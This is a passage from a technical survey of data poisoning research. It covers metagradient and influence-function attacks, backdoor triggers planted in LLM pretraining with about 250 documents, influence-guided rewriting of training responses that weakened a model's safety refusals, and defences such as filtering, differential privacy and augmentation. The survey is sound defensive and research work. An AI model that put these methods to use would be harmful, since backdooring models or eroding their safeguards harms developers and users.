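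$$S = \frac{1}{h}\left| \frac{f(z + 2hv) - f(z + hv)}{h} - \frac{f(z + hv) - f(z)}{h} \right|$$

For example, let $h$ be 0.1. If the three losses are 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04, both slopes are 0.2 and $S$ is zero. If they are 1.00, 1.02 and 0.97, the slope goes from 0.2 to $-0.5$ and $S$ is 7. Computing $S$ doesn't require a metagradient, so errors in computing metagradients can't affect it.

Engstrom and colleagues compare the smoothness of training procedures using a score based on the trained weights rather than the loss. A weight counts towards smoothness if it moves in the same direction from the first model to the second and from the second to the third, and against it if it reverses. Each weight counts in proportion to its overall change between the first and third models, so the score runs from $-1$ to 1. If one weight moves by 0.1 twice in the same direction, and another moves by 0.1 and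 then back by 0.2, the score is $(0.2 - 0.1)/0.3$, or about 0.33.

This weighting can understate reversals. A weight that moves by 0.1 and returns exactly to where it started has no overall change, so it doesn't count. The score also covers only one random direction from one starting dataset. It still strongly predicted how far metagradient steps could raise a model's validation loss, which a poisoner needs to know.

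The main test used ResNet-9, a small image network, with random changes to the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Standard training was not metasmooth. Several changes helped:

- making the layers wider
- putting batch normalisation before each activation function instead of after it
- scaling down the network's final outputs.

Batch size also mattered. In the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling, because a tiny change in the input can switch which value is the largest, while an average changes gradually. For models trained with Adam, they added a small constant inside the square root that the optimiser divides each update by, because the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. The smoothest versions of ResNet-9 were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

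### Poisoning CIFAR-10

For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and another 10,000 for validation. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the training images (2.5%) and wanted to lower accuracy on unseen images in general. The poisons started as ordinary training images. In each round, the attacker trained a new ResNet-9 from random weights on reshuffled data that included the current poisons, computed the metagradient of its loss on a batch of validation images, and moved the poisons in the direction that raised the loss:

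$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big(z + \eta \, \text{sign}(\nabla_z \phi)\big)$$

This is the projected step from adversarial examples, but the projection is much looser because the result only has to be a valid image with a valid label. A pixel can go from black to white. The attack also optimises the labels, and a label may mix several classes. Starting from new random weights in each round should keep the poisons from depending on a single run, much as restarting the surrogates does in MetaPoison.

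| Victim's training procedure | Accuracy with clean data | Accuracy with 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Modified to be metasmooth | 92.4% | 78% |
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 82.6% |

Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points, several times the share of data the attacker altered. For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues note that a single-layer network reaches 83% on clean CIFAR-10.

The result for ordinary training matters more for security, because a real attacker can't make the victim use average pooling. Poisons computed for the metasmooth version still lowered the ordinary version's accuracy by 10.2 points, so an attacker can compute poisons on a smoother surrogate and use them against a victim whose own metagradients would be useless. But the two versions were closely related, so the experiment shows little about transfer to a different architecture.

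The training run was also short. The paper's main text gives 12 epochs and its list of settings gives 18, which at 250 images per batch means 1,920 or 2,880 steps. MetaPoison's victim models trained for 80,000 steps. REPLAY's memory use grows slowly with the number of steps, but its computation grows at least in proportion, and the attacker has to repeat that computation for every update to the poisons.

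These figures can't be compared directly with those of gradient matching or MetaPoison's targeted attack, because the metagradient attack lowers overall accuracy and lets the attacker make visible changes to examples and choose their labels. A victim might notice both the altered examples and the drop in accuracy. In principle, an attacker could run the same procedure with a targeted adversarial loss and a tight perturbation bound, but Engstrom and colleagues didn't try this.

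### Gradient Cancelling, the attack it was compared with

The comparison in the CIFAR-10 experiment was with Gradient Cancelling, which reduced accuracy by less than one point. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, developed it from an earlier attack on simpler models. The attacker first picks the weights $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ of a poorly performing model close to the clean one, and then looks for poisons that would make training stop there. At those weights, the poisons' gradients must cancel the clean data's gradients:

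$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta_{\text{bad}}) + \sum_{\text{poisons}} \nabla_\theta L(x_j, y_j; \theta_{\text{bad}}) = 0$$

Since $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ stays fixed, the attacker can adjust the poisons without differentiating through training. If the attacker wants a slope of 0 in the line-fitting example, the gradients of the two clean points, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, at that slope add up to $-1 - 4 = -5$. A poison at $(x, y)$ contributes $-xy$, so one at $(1, -5)$ contributes 5 and cancels them, and refitting the line gives a slope of 0.

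Lu and colleagues wanted to know why availability attacks had been so weak. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, an earlier attack that added 3% poisoned data lowered accuracy from 99.13% to 98.02%. Directly overwriting the network's weights lowered it to 73.24%, even though this changed the weights less than the poisoning did. Either the attackers had not optimised their poisons well enough, or no small set of poisons could produce such bad weights.

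For some models, they proved a minimum budget. In logistic regression, multiply each input by its label (1 or $-1$) and let $t$ be the model's score for the result. The inner product of that example's gradient with the weights is then $-t/(1 + e^t)$, which is never below about $-0.28$. If the average clean gradient at $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ has an inner product of 0.07 with the weights, the attacker needs at least $0.07/0.28 = 0.25$ poisons per clean example to cancel it, whatever the poisons look like. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because a single extreme example, like the poison at $(1, -5)$, can have an arbitrarily large gradient.

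Cancelling the gradient doesn't guarantee success against a neural network, because training can end at many different points and a victim who starts from random weights may never come near $\theta_{\text{bad}}$. The metagradient attack avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't choose the final weights in advance and can improve the poisons using the models that training produces.

The size of the metagradient attack's advantage depends on the constraints placed on each attack. Lu and colleagues had reported larger accuracy drops for Gradient Cancelling, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that poisons be valid images with pixel values in the normal range. Lu and colleagues also cite their earlier attack, which lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 percentage points with 3% poisoned data. The metagradient attack could also optimise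 labels, whereas Lu and colleagues describe their attacks as clean-label, so some of its advantage may come from the labels rather than the exact gradient.

### Predicting what happens when data are removed

The same gradient can show which training examples a model's behaviour depends on. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ in the loss, normally 1, and use REPLAY to compute how the trained model's loss on a test example changes with each weight. Writing that loss as $f(w)$, they predict the effect of a different dataset with the linear approximation

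$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

Removing an example sets its weight to 0. If three removed examples have derivatives of 0.02, $-0.01$ and 0.005, the predicted change in the loss is $-0.015$. Koh and Liang estimated these derivatives, known as the influence function, by implicit differentiation, but MAGIC doesn't assume that training reached an optimum.

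To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the rankings of the predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20%, the most they tested, because the linear approximation holds only near the original dataset.

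This is good evidence that the gradients are correct and useful for small changes. It is weaker evidence about poisoning, because the test removed examples at random, while an attacker makes deliberate changes and pushes them as far as possible. The training procedure also has to be metasmooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point was often enough to make it so, but the gradient then leaves out the effect of any data used in those steps.

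The test also kept the initial weights and data order fixed when retraining. MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data, but a poisoner usually can't know which initial weights and data order the victim will use. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the predictions over several random seeds would give the average behaviour of the training procedure, but would take several times as much compute.

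In an experiment on real text, the most influential passages varied with the seed. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters on 118 passages about animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia, mixed with 118 random Wikipedia passages. They ran MAGIC with five different data orders. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages were all the volunteers' in every run, though not always the same ten. The passage the paper lists as the most consistent was in the top ten in four of the five runs.

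Within each run, the predicted and actual effects of removing data had a rank correlation of 1.00. Each check used only five subsets, and a random order would match five items exactly once in 120 tries, but ten perfect results in a row are very unlikely to be luck. An influence estimate can therefore be accurate for one run and still rank individual documents differently from the next run. (That passages about animal welfare had the most influence on questions about animal welfare is not surprising, since the random passages were about other things.)

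For a single test example, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each further test example needs its own backward pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce the compute needed for many test examples. The extra compute is less of a problem for poisoners, who can combine all their targets into one adversarial loss and compute a single metagradient. Other researchers have used the method to choose data. For example, *GUILD* (2026) uses it to select demonstrations for training robots.

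### Training a model to write the data

Derivatives with respect to example weights also offer a way around the difficulty that text has no pixels to adjust. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, use them to train a second language model, the generator, to write training text with a chosen effect on a target model. The generator writes a batch of texts, and a fresh copy of the target model trains on them. The metagradient then gives each text a reward:

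$$r_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\Phi$ is the property to increase in the trained target model and $w_i$ is the weight of text $i$. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes texts with high rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats. Without the metagradient, each training run would produce only one score for the whole batch, with no indication of which texts had helped.

The generator was a version of Llama 3.2. Its instructions were to paraphrase Wikipedia articles and did not include the hidden goal. In one experiment, Thrush and colleagues tried to make training draw a QR code in GPT-2's weights. They took a 21-by-21 patch of the matrix that GPT-2 uses to predict tokens, and rewarded texts that moved each weight in the patch up or down according to the pattern. After 200 updates to the generator, training GPT-2 on its paraphrases for 96 steps produced a code that a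 phone could scan.

Each of those 200 updates used 98,304 paraphrases, so the generator wrote nearly 20 million in all to control the direction of 441 weights. Thrush and colleagues had the resources to run the experiment only once, and didn't validate the generator on articles outside its training set. They therefore studied a smaller version with more runs, in which the pattern was the number 67 on a 6-by-7 patch. The generated text still looked like ordinary paraphrases. Only the setup that used Adam and differentiated through all 96 steps drew the pattern perfectly, and it did so on the second attempt, with a different sample of articles.

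They also tried goals that readers could recognise in the text:

| Goal for the target model | What the generator learned to do |
|---|---|
| Lower loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text | Write its paraphrases in that language |
| Lower loss on a random 32-character identifier | Write out the identifier |

In these experiments the target model was another copy of Llama 3.2, and limited compute allowed only one training step per metagradient. The effect on languages still lasted through longer training. After training on 10 million tokens of generated text, the target model's perplexity on German passages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, fell from 134 to 64. For a base version of Llama 3.2 that played no part in training the generator, perplexity fell from 93 to 35.

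### The optimiser matters

The method worked well only when the metagradient accounted for Adam. When Thrush and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent instead, the generator did not draw the patterns, switch to the right language or produce the identifier. For a single step of gradient descent, the reward is proportional to the inner product between the text's training gradient and the gradient of the goal, the quantity on which gradient matching is based. Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, so the same text can have a different effect. An attack that leaves out the victim's optimiser may optimise the wrong quantity, although gradient matching works on image models without this correction.

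Thrush and colleagues prove that their rewards lead to approximately the right update for the generator, but the proof assumes plain gradient descent and a convex loss, so it doesn't cover language models trained with Adam. They expect a similar result to hold for Adam, but the support for using the method with language models comes from the experiments.

Thrush and colleagues warn that an adversary could use the technique for subtle data poisoning, but their experiments don't yet demonstrate such an attack. The target models trained only on generated text, a poison budget of 100%, and nobody tested mixing a small amount of that text into a larger dataset. The innocuous-looking paraphrases changed a pattern in the weights rather than a behaviour that a user would notice. When the goal was a behaviour, the successful generators produced text that openly displayed it, which a filter could look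 for.

One result suggests the text doesn't always have to be so obvious. The generators trained with plain gradient descent failed to write in the right language, yet training on their text lowered the target model's perplexity on German passages from 134 to 99. Thrush and colleagues don't explain which features of the text caused this.

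## 2026: editing training documents with influence estimates

An attacker who uses exact metagradients has to replay training for every update to the poisons, whereas an influence function needs only the trained model. Koh and Liang used influence functions in 2017 to poison a classifier built on frozen features. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to networks whose layers are all trained, including small language models. The attacker makes small edits to existing training documents instead of adding new ones. They have a surrogate model and a representative sample of the training data, but don't control the order of the documents or any later fine-tuning.

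The attacker first picks a quantity $f(\theta)$ to increase, such as the log-probability that the model gives a photograph of a car the label "ship". They then compute the vector

$$v = (\hat{G} + \lambda I)^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat{G}$ is an approximation to the Hessian and $\lambda$ is a small damping constant. The influence of a training example $z$ on $f$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(z; \hat\theta), \, v \big\rangle$$

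A negative score means that giving the example more weight is predicted to lower $f$. The attacker selects the 100 examples with the most negative scores, which currently work against the goal. (One passage of the paper defines $f$ as a loss, which would reverse this interpretation of the sign.) In a comparison on images, this selection had a stronger effect than choosing examples at random, those with the most positive scores, or those with the largest scores in absolute value.

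The attacker finds the edits by differentiating the same score with respect to the example, as Koh and Liang did. The attacker then changes the example with projected gradient steps in the direction that should raise $f$, puts it back into the dataset, and retrains the model.

Gradient matching uses the same mixed second derivative but replaces $v$ with the target's gradient. The inverse Hessian in $v$ gives more weight to directions where the loss is flat, so Infusion, like other implicit methods, can overestimate the effect on a victim who stops training early.

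### EK-FAC: a cheaper inverse Hessian

Rosser and colleagues replace the full Hessian with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). EK-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues, so adding the damping constant makes it invertible. It then handles each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers.

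Within a layer, the gradient for the weight that connects one input to one output is the product $a\delta$. Here $a$ is the value of the input and $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The older K-FAC method assumes that the sizes of $a$ and $\delta$ are unrelated, so that it can average them separately. It therefore needs only a matrix $A$ that describes the inputs and a matrix $S$ that describes the output slopes:

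$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying the whole of one matrix by each entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. $A$ and $S$ have a million entries each, and inverting them is enough to invert the approximation.

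The assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight and two training examples, one with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 3$ and the other with $a = 3$ and $\delta = 1$. The gradient $a\delta$ is 3 for both, so the average squared gradient is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$, which is 5, by the average of $\delta^2$, also 5, and gets 25, so it would underestimate how far the weight moves by a factor of about 2.8. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct 9 here.

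Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found it about as accurate as older estimators and orders of magnitude faster at the inverse-Hessian step. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reduces storage by compressing each training gradient and keeping one bit per number. An attacker could therefore rank documents with models much larger than those in the *Infusion* experiments, though the estimates may not be accurate.

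### Two thousand attacks on CIFAR-10

For the image experiments, Rosser and colleagues trained a very small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. For each of 200 test images, they tried to shift the model's prediction towards each of the ten classes, for 2,000 attacks in total. Each attack edited 100 training images (0.2%) and then repeated only the tenth epoch, starting from the model saved after the ninth.

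The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 attacks, by an average of 23 percentage points. The target class was the model's top prediction in 10% of cases before the attack and 37% after. The initial 10% were 200 cases that needed no attack, because one of the ten targets for each image was the class the model already predicted. Of the other 1,800 attacks, 547 changed the prediction to the target class, a success rate of 30%.

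Rosser and colleagues also ran 50 experiments with each of three simpler changes to the training set:

| Change to the training set | Effect on the target class's probability |
|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size on 100 images | Close to none |
| One image replaced by a copy of the test image with the target label | Much smaller than Infusion's |
| 100 images replaced by such copies | Larger than Infusion's overall, though Infusion came close in some experiments |

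The noise result shows that the direction of the edits matters. The other two results place the effect of 100 edited images between that of one mislabelled copy and that of 100. Rosser and colleagues describe Infusion as competitive with direct insertion, but without a test of five or ten copies, it is unclear how many edited images it takes to match one mislabelled copy. The mislabelled copies are much easier for a victim to spot, since each is a picture of a car labelled "ship".

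### What one epoch of retraining leaves untested

In these experiments, the victim starts from the attacker's network after nine-tenths of its training and trains on each edited image once. MetaPoison and gradient matching were tested under harder conditions, because their victims trained from scratch with new random weights. The 30% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the edits would affect a victim who starts from different weights or fine-tunes the model afterwards.

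Rosser and colleagues varied the length of retraining, from the last epoch alone to all ten. The effect generally shrank as retraining got longer, even though the model saw the edited images more often. They suggest that a longer run gives the model more opportunity to recover, and that the linear approximation gets worse as the weights move further. They conclude there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

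Transfer between architectures was weak and uneven. Rosser and colleagues made edits with the small ResNet and with a simple convolutional network, then tested each set on both, using three images for every pair of true and target classes. Edits transferred better from the convolutional network to the ResNet than in the other direction. Edits tested on the other architecture often raised the target class's probability by 20 to 50 percentage points, whereas random noise raised it by at most 10. But the published charts show the best result for each pair of classes, so a typical attack probably did worse.

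### Ciphers and children's stories

The next experiments used a 4.8-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Rosser and colleagues trained it on 30,000 examples of the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The prompt states the shift, and the researchers tried to make the model use a different one. They edited 100 examples, or 0.3% of the data (the paper gives 0.03%), and again repeated only the last of ten epochs.

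This was an easier problem than editing text. The edits changed the embeddings directly during retraining, and Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who only supplies documents couldn't do this. The edits still rarely changed the model's answer. In one case, the prompt asked for a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted 9. The log-probability of a shift of 9 rose by 2.24 relative to that of the correct shift, so the ratio of their probabilities grew about ninefold. The model still gave the correct answer because it had been so confident in it before the edits.

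The attack worked better when the model already gave the wrong shift some probability. Rosser and colleagues tested every pair of shifts on alphabets of 26 and 29 letters, for a total of 1,517 experiments. The correlation between the model's original loss on the target shift and the change in that loss after the attack was 0.36 for the 26-letter alphabet and 0.65 for the 29-letter one. They conclude that the method mainly amplifies behaviour the model has already learned. The 26-letter result is fairly weak support for this, since a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

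The number of letters in the alphabet also affected how well the attack worked. Transformers often learn this kind of arithmetic by representing letters as positions on a circle. With 26 letters, shifts that share a factor with 26 were easier to attack than those that don't. With 29 letters, no shift shares a factor with the alphabet size because 29 is prime, and attacks were less successful throughout. Rosser and colleagues take this as evidence that the edits exploit the model's internal representation, though outside this toy problem nobody knows in advance what representation to look for.

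The last experiment used real words. Rosser and colleagues trained a language model with 8 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple stories, and tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another. The quantity to increase was

$$f(\theta) = \sum_{t} \Big[ \log p_\theta(w_{\text{target}} \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(w_{\text{probe}} \mid x_{<t}) \Big]$$

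summed over the positions $t$ where the original animal, $w_{\text{probe}}$, appears in held-out stories. As in the earlier relaxation of Guo and colleagues, the attacker adjusts a distribution over the vocabulary at each position. At the end, they take the likeliest token at each position. This changed about 19 tokens per document, or a tenth of its text.

The attacker edited 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps (about 0.3% of the run) and retrained only for those steps. In 90 experiments with different pairs of animals, $f$ usually rose, and the target animal's probability rose more than that of the eight uninvolved animals. But the target overtook the original animal at only 0.1% of positions on average. The edits are also hard to explain. In one story, where the aim was to replace "bee" with "cat", the optimisation removed "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive".

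Rosser and colleagues attribute the weak result to the larger model, the smaller share of poisoned data, less accurate influence estimates and the restriction to real tokens. All four changed at once between the image and story experiments, so we can't tell from the results how much each one mattered. The cipher experiment didn't have the restriction to real tokens, and the attack still failed because of the model's confidence, which suggests that the restriction isn't the only obstacle.

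### Reweighting against rewriting

An influence score can be useful for choosing documents even if it is a poor guide to small edits. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated how they chose examples from how they changed them. They fine-tuned four open language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 instructions and responses. They studied the models' tendency to decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer.

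They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by influence on this behaviour and took 1,600 (2.5%) from each end, labelling them "helpful" or "harmful" according to the predicted effect of training on them. They then retrained each model from its starting point after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight in the loss, or replacing their responses. Random selections of the same size served as controls.

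Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and often no larger than for random examples. Changing the weights by other amounts didn't help. Rewriting the responses so that they declined to answer worked much better. This is the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
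|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples chosen by the ranking clearly worked better than rewriting random ones, except for the "harmful" examples on Gemma3-4B, where the difference was small. Some of the increase came from refusing too often. On Qwen3.5-2B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 75% to 64% when the "harmful" examples were rewritten.

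The failure of deletion is odd because an influence function estimates the effect of changing an example's weight. The estimate applies to very small changes, and removing 1,600 examples isn't one, but MAGIC's exact gradients predicted the effect of removing 1% of the data very well. The failure may therefore come from the EK-FAC approximation or from the choice of target, since Luo and colleagues computed influence on the probability of certain refusals and then measured how often the model refused. *Concept Influence* also complicates the negative result. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four narrow datasets of harmful or faulty answers and used attribution scores to choose examples whose removal would make the model behave better or worse. Filtering may be easier when the data are narrow and one kind of example causes the behaviour.

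The rankings transfer between models, which may be the most useful finding for an attacker. Luo and colleagues used the ranking from the 1-billion-parameter model to choose examples for the other three, and rewriting those examples generally still had much more effect than rewriting random ones. An attacker could therefore choose documents using a small surrogate model. In a comparison on the smallest model, EK-FAC scores outperformed the plain inner product of gradients, so the curvature correction seems worth computing for this purpose.

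The advantage over random selection was less consistent when Luo and colleagues weakened OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests by rewriting training responses to encourage compliance. On the HarmBench test set, the safety score fell from 84% to 42% with the "helpful" examples and to 63% with random ones. On the WildJailbreak test set, it fell from 79% to 33% with the "helpful" examples and to 35% with random ones, so the ranking made almost no difference.

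These rewritten responses are stock phrases that openly show the behaviour, written without using gradients. The experiment therefore supports using influence to decide where to place explicit examples, but provides little evidence about the subtle edits that Infusion is meant to make.

### Plain insertion as a yardstick

An attacker who can add documents may not need influence estimates. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They trained 72 models, varying the model size, the amount of clean data and the random seed.

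With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents worked about as well on the largest model, where they were 0.00016% of the training tokens, as on the smallest, which trained on far less clean data. This is much stronger evidence that the number of poisons needed is constant than the single secret that Bouaziz and colleagues tested. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

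Infusion edited 100 documents and barely changed a model with 8 million parameters, but the two attacks have different goals. A trigger phrase is rare, so hardly any clean documents train the model on what should follow it. In the animal experiment, the edits had to change predictions that thousands of ordinary stories reinforce. The constant number may not apply to broader goals either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured how much randomly poisoned pretraining data worsened a model's predictions on clean text in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (2026). The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, so adding clean data does help the victim against that kind of attack.

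In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives further training. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean data. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. The *Infusion* experiments on text don't include a comparable test.

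Crafting could help conceal an attack, since an edited document doesn't have to show the behaviour that the attacker wants. Rosser and colleagues argue that such edits might pass filters that look for toxic or garbled text, but they didn't run any filters. So far, concealed attacks have been weaker. Wallace and colleagues, in their work on hidden triggers, and Bouaziz and colleagues, in theirs on secret prompts, also found that inserting the desired behaviour openly was more effective than hiding it.

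Some text can influence a model without being hidden or suspicious. The volunteers in the Wikipedia study by Brazilek and colleagues made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced statements about animal welfare that followed the site's rules. They used no gradients and weren't attacking anything. To trace the effect, the researchers paired 36 of the added sections with other sections of the same articles, then ranked them by how well their gradients on an 8-billion-parameter model matched those of test questions. The volunteers' sections made up 68% of the top five for questions about animal welfare and 52% for other questions about the same companies and people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

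Brazilek and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on the volunteers' text alone. Its perplexity on animal welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4, while a model fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text scored 12.4. The test passages are described as held-out in the abstract, but the methods section seems to describe testing on the same passages used for training, which would make the improvement unsurprising. Either way, the volunteers' text made up all of the fine-tuning data, a far larger share than it would in pretraining.

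The passages that most consistently ranked as influential contained concrete details, such as a company's commitment to stop using eggs from caged hens by a specific date. Brief statements of a politician's position ranked lower. Brazilek and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, but didn't test whether a chatbot would answer questions about animals differently.

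## 2018 to 2026: defences and how well they hold

A victim can remove poisons before training, train in a way that weakens them, or repair the model afterwards. How well these defences work depends on whether the attacker expects them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the poisons to get past it. Some published defences have never been tested against an adaptive attack, so their results are best read as upper limits on the protection they give.

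### Filtering the training set

A filter scores how unusual each training example is and removes the most unusual ones, for instance the top 5% of each class. The reasoning is that a poison has to differ from clean data to change the model much, so it should stand out. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied filters that use five different scores:

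- the distance from the average of the example's class
- that distance measured only along the line between the two class averages
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- the distance from the main directions in which the data vary
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

None of the existing attacks tested got past these filters, but attacks designed with the filters in mind did. A nearest-neighbour score depends on only a few nearby examples. If an attacker places six identical poisons far from all the clean data, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so none looks unusual. A class average is harder to manipulate because a small share of poisons hardly moves it. Against filters based on class averages, the attacker adds the filter's limit to the bilevel problem as a constraint, which restricts the search to poisons that would pass.

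With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a linear SVM's test error from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, despite the filters. This is a worst case, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the filter. Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on regularisation, because a model that can't fit a few poisoned examples separately may shift its whole boundary to fit them. Demontis and colleagues had found that strongly regularised models usually resisted poisoning better, so the effect of regularisation seems to depend on the attack.

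For deep networks, filters usually compare features instead of pixels. Feature collision places poisons near the target in feature space, which makes them outliers in their own class, but gradient matching doesn't need to place them there. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on gradient matching with 2,000 poisons, all from one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. When the filter removed 500 images, an average of 248 were poisons, compared with 200 expected from random removal. When it removed 1,000, 467 were poisons, compared with 400 expected from random removal.

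Filters did better in a later test in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), which used the common benchmark with 500 poisons and a bound of 8. The spectral signatures filter, which detects images that stand out along the direction in which features vary most, lowered the success of gradient matching from 45% to 10% and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.0%. The poisons made up a tenth of their class in this test and two-fifths in the earlier one, which may explain part of the difference. In a shorter training run, the nearest-neighbour filter Deep k-NN lowered success only from 25% to 21%. The attacker hadn't adapted to any of these filters.

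Similarly, text filters caught the near-gibberish poisons of Bouaziz and colleagues but missed some of those that Li and colleagues studied.

### Limiting each example's gradient

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result of training. In its simplest form, it requires that replacing one example change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^q$, where $q$ is a small number. Replacing $k$ examples can change that probability by at most a factor of $e^{kq}$. If $q$ is 0.001, 500 poisons could raise a 10% chance of misclassifying the target to at most about 16.5%. If $q$ is 0.01, the factor is about 148, which puts the upper bound above 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection in this case.

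The usual method clips each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the total:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha}{|B_t|}\left(\sum_{i \in B_t} \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) g_i + \text{noise}\right)$$

With $C = 1$, clipping shortens the gradient $(3, 4)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$. This stops an example with a very long gradient from dominating the update. But gradient matching optimises the gradient's direction, which clipping doesn't change, so the defence has to rely mostly on the noise.

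Geiping and colleagues therefore kept the clipping fixed and increased the noise, using CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and a bound of 16. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. To save computation, they clipped the gradient of each batch instead of each example. This doesn't limit how much a single poisoned example contributes within a batch, so the models they tested lacked the formal guarantee.

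*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) compares how well clipping and noise work against an attacker who is unaware of the defence and one who knows the noise level and applies the same clipping and noise while computing the poisons. At one noise level, the defence cut attack success from 90% to 1% against the unaware attacker, but only to 40% against the one who adapted. It lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 81.6% in both cases.

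### Mixing images during training

Borgnia and colleagues looked for a defence with smaller drawbacks. A targeted attack makes the model mislabel a small region around the target, and they expected strong data augmentation to smooth out such regions. They tested four kinds. Mixup takes a weighted average of two images and of their labels, so an image that is 60% frog and 40% truck gets a label in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and cutout blanks out a rectangle. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

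The adaptive attacker trained the surrogate with the same augmentation as the victim. This raised the attack's success rate from 45% to 72% against mixup but lowered it from 75% to 60% against CutMix. An attacker would therefore do better not to adapt to CutMix, so 75% is the fairer measure of its protection.

The title's claim that there is no accuracy tradeoff holds for ordinary mixup, CutMix and cutout, which cost less than one percentage point. But all three left the better of the two attacks with a success rate of at least 72%. Mixing four images at a time cost about 5 points of accuracy and MaxUp about 6, and these gave more protection. (The paper reports 20 runs per figure, but some of the percentages, such as 1% and 72%, are impossible with 20 runs.)

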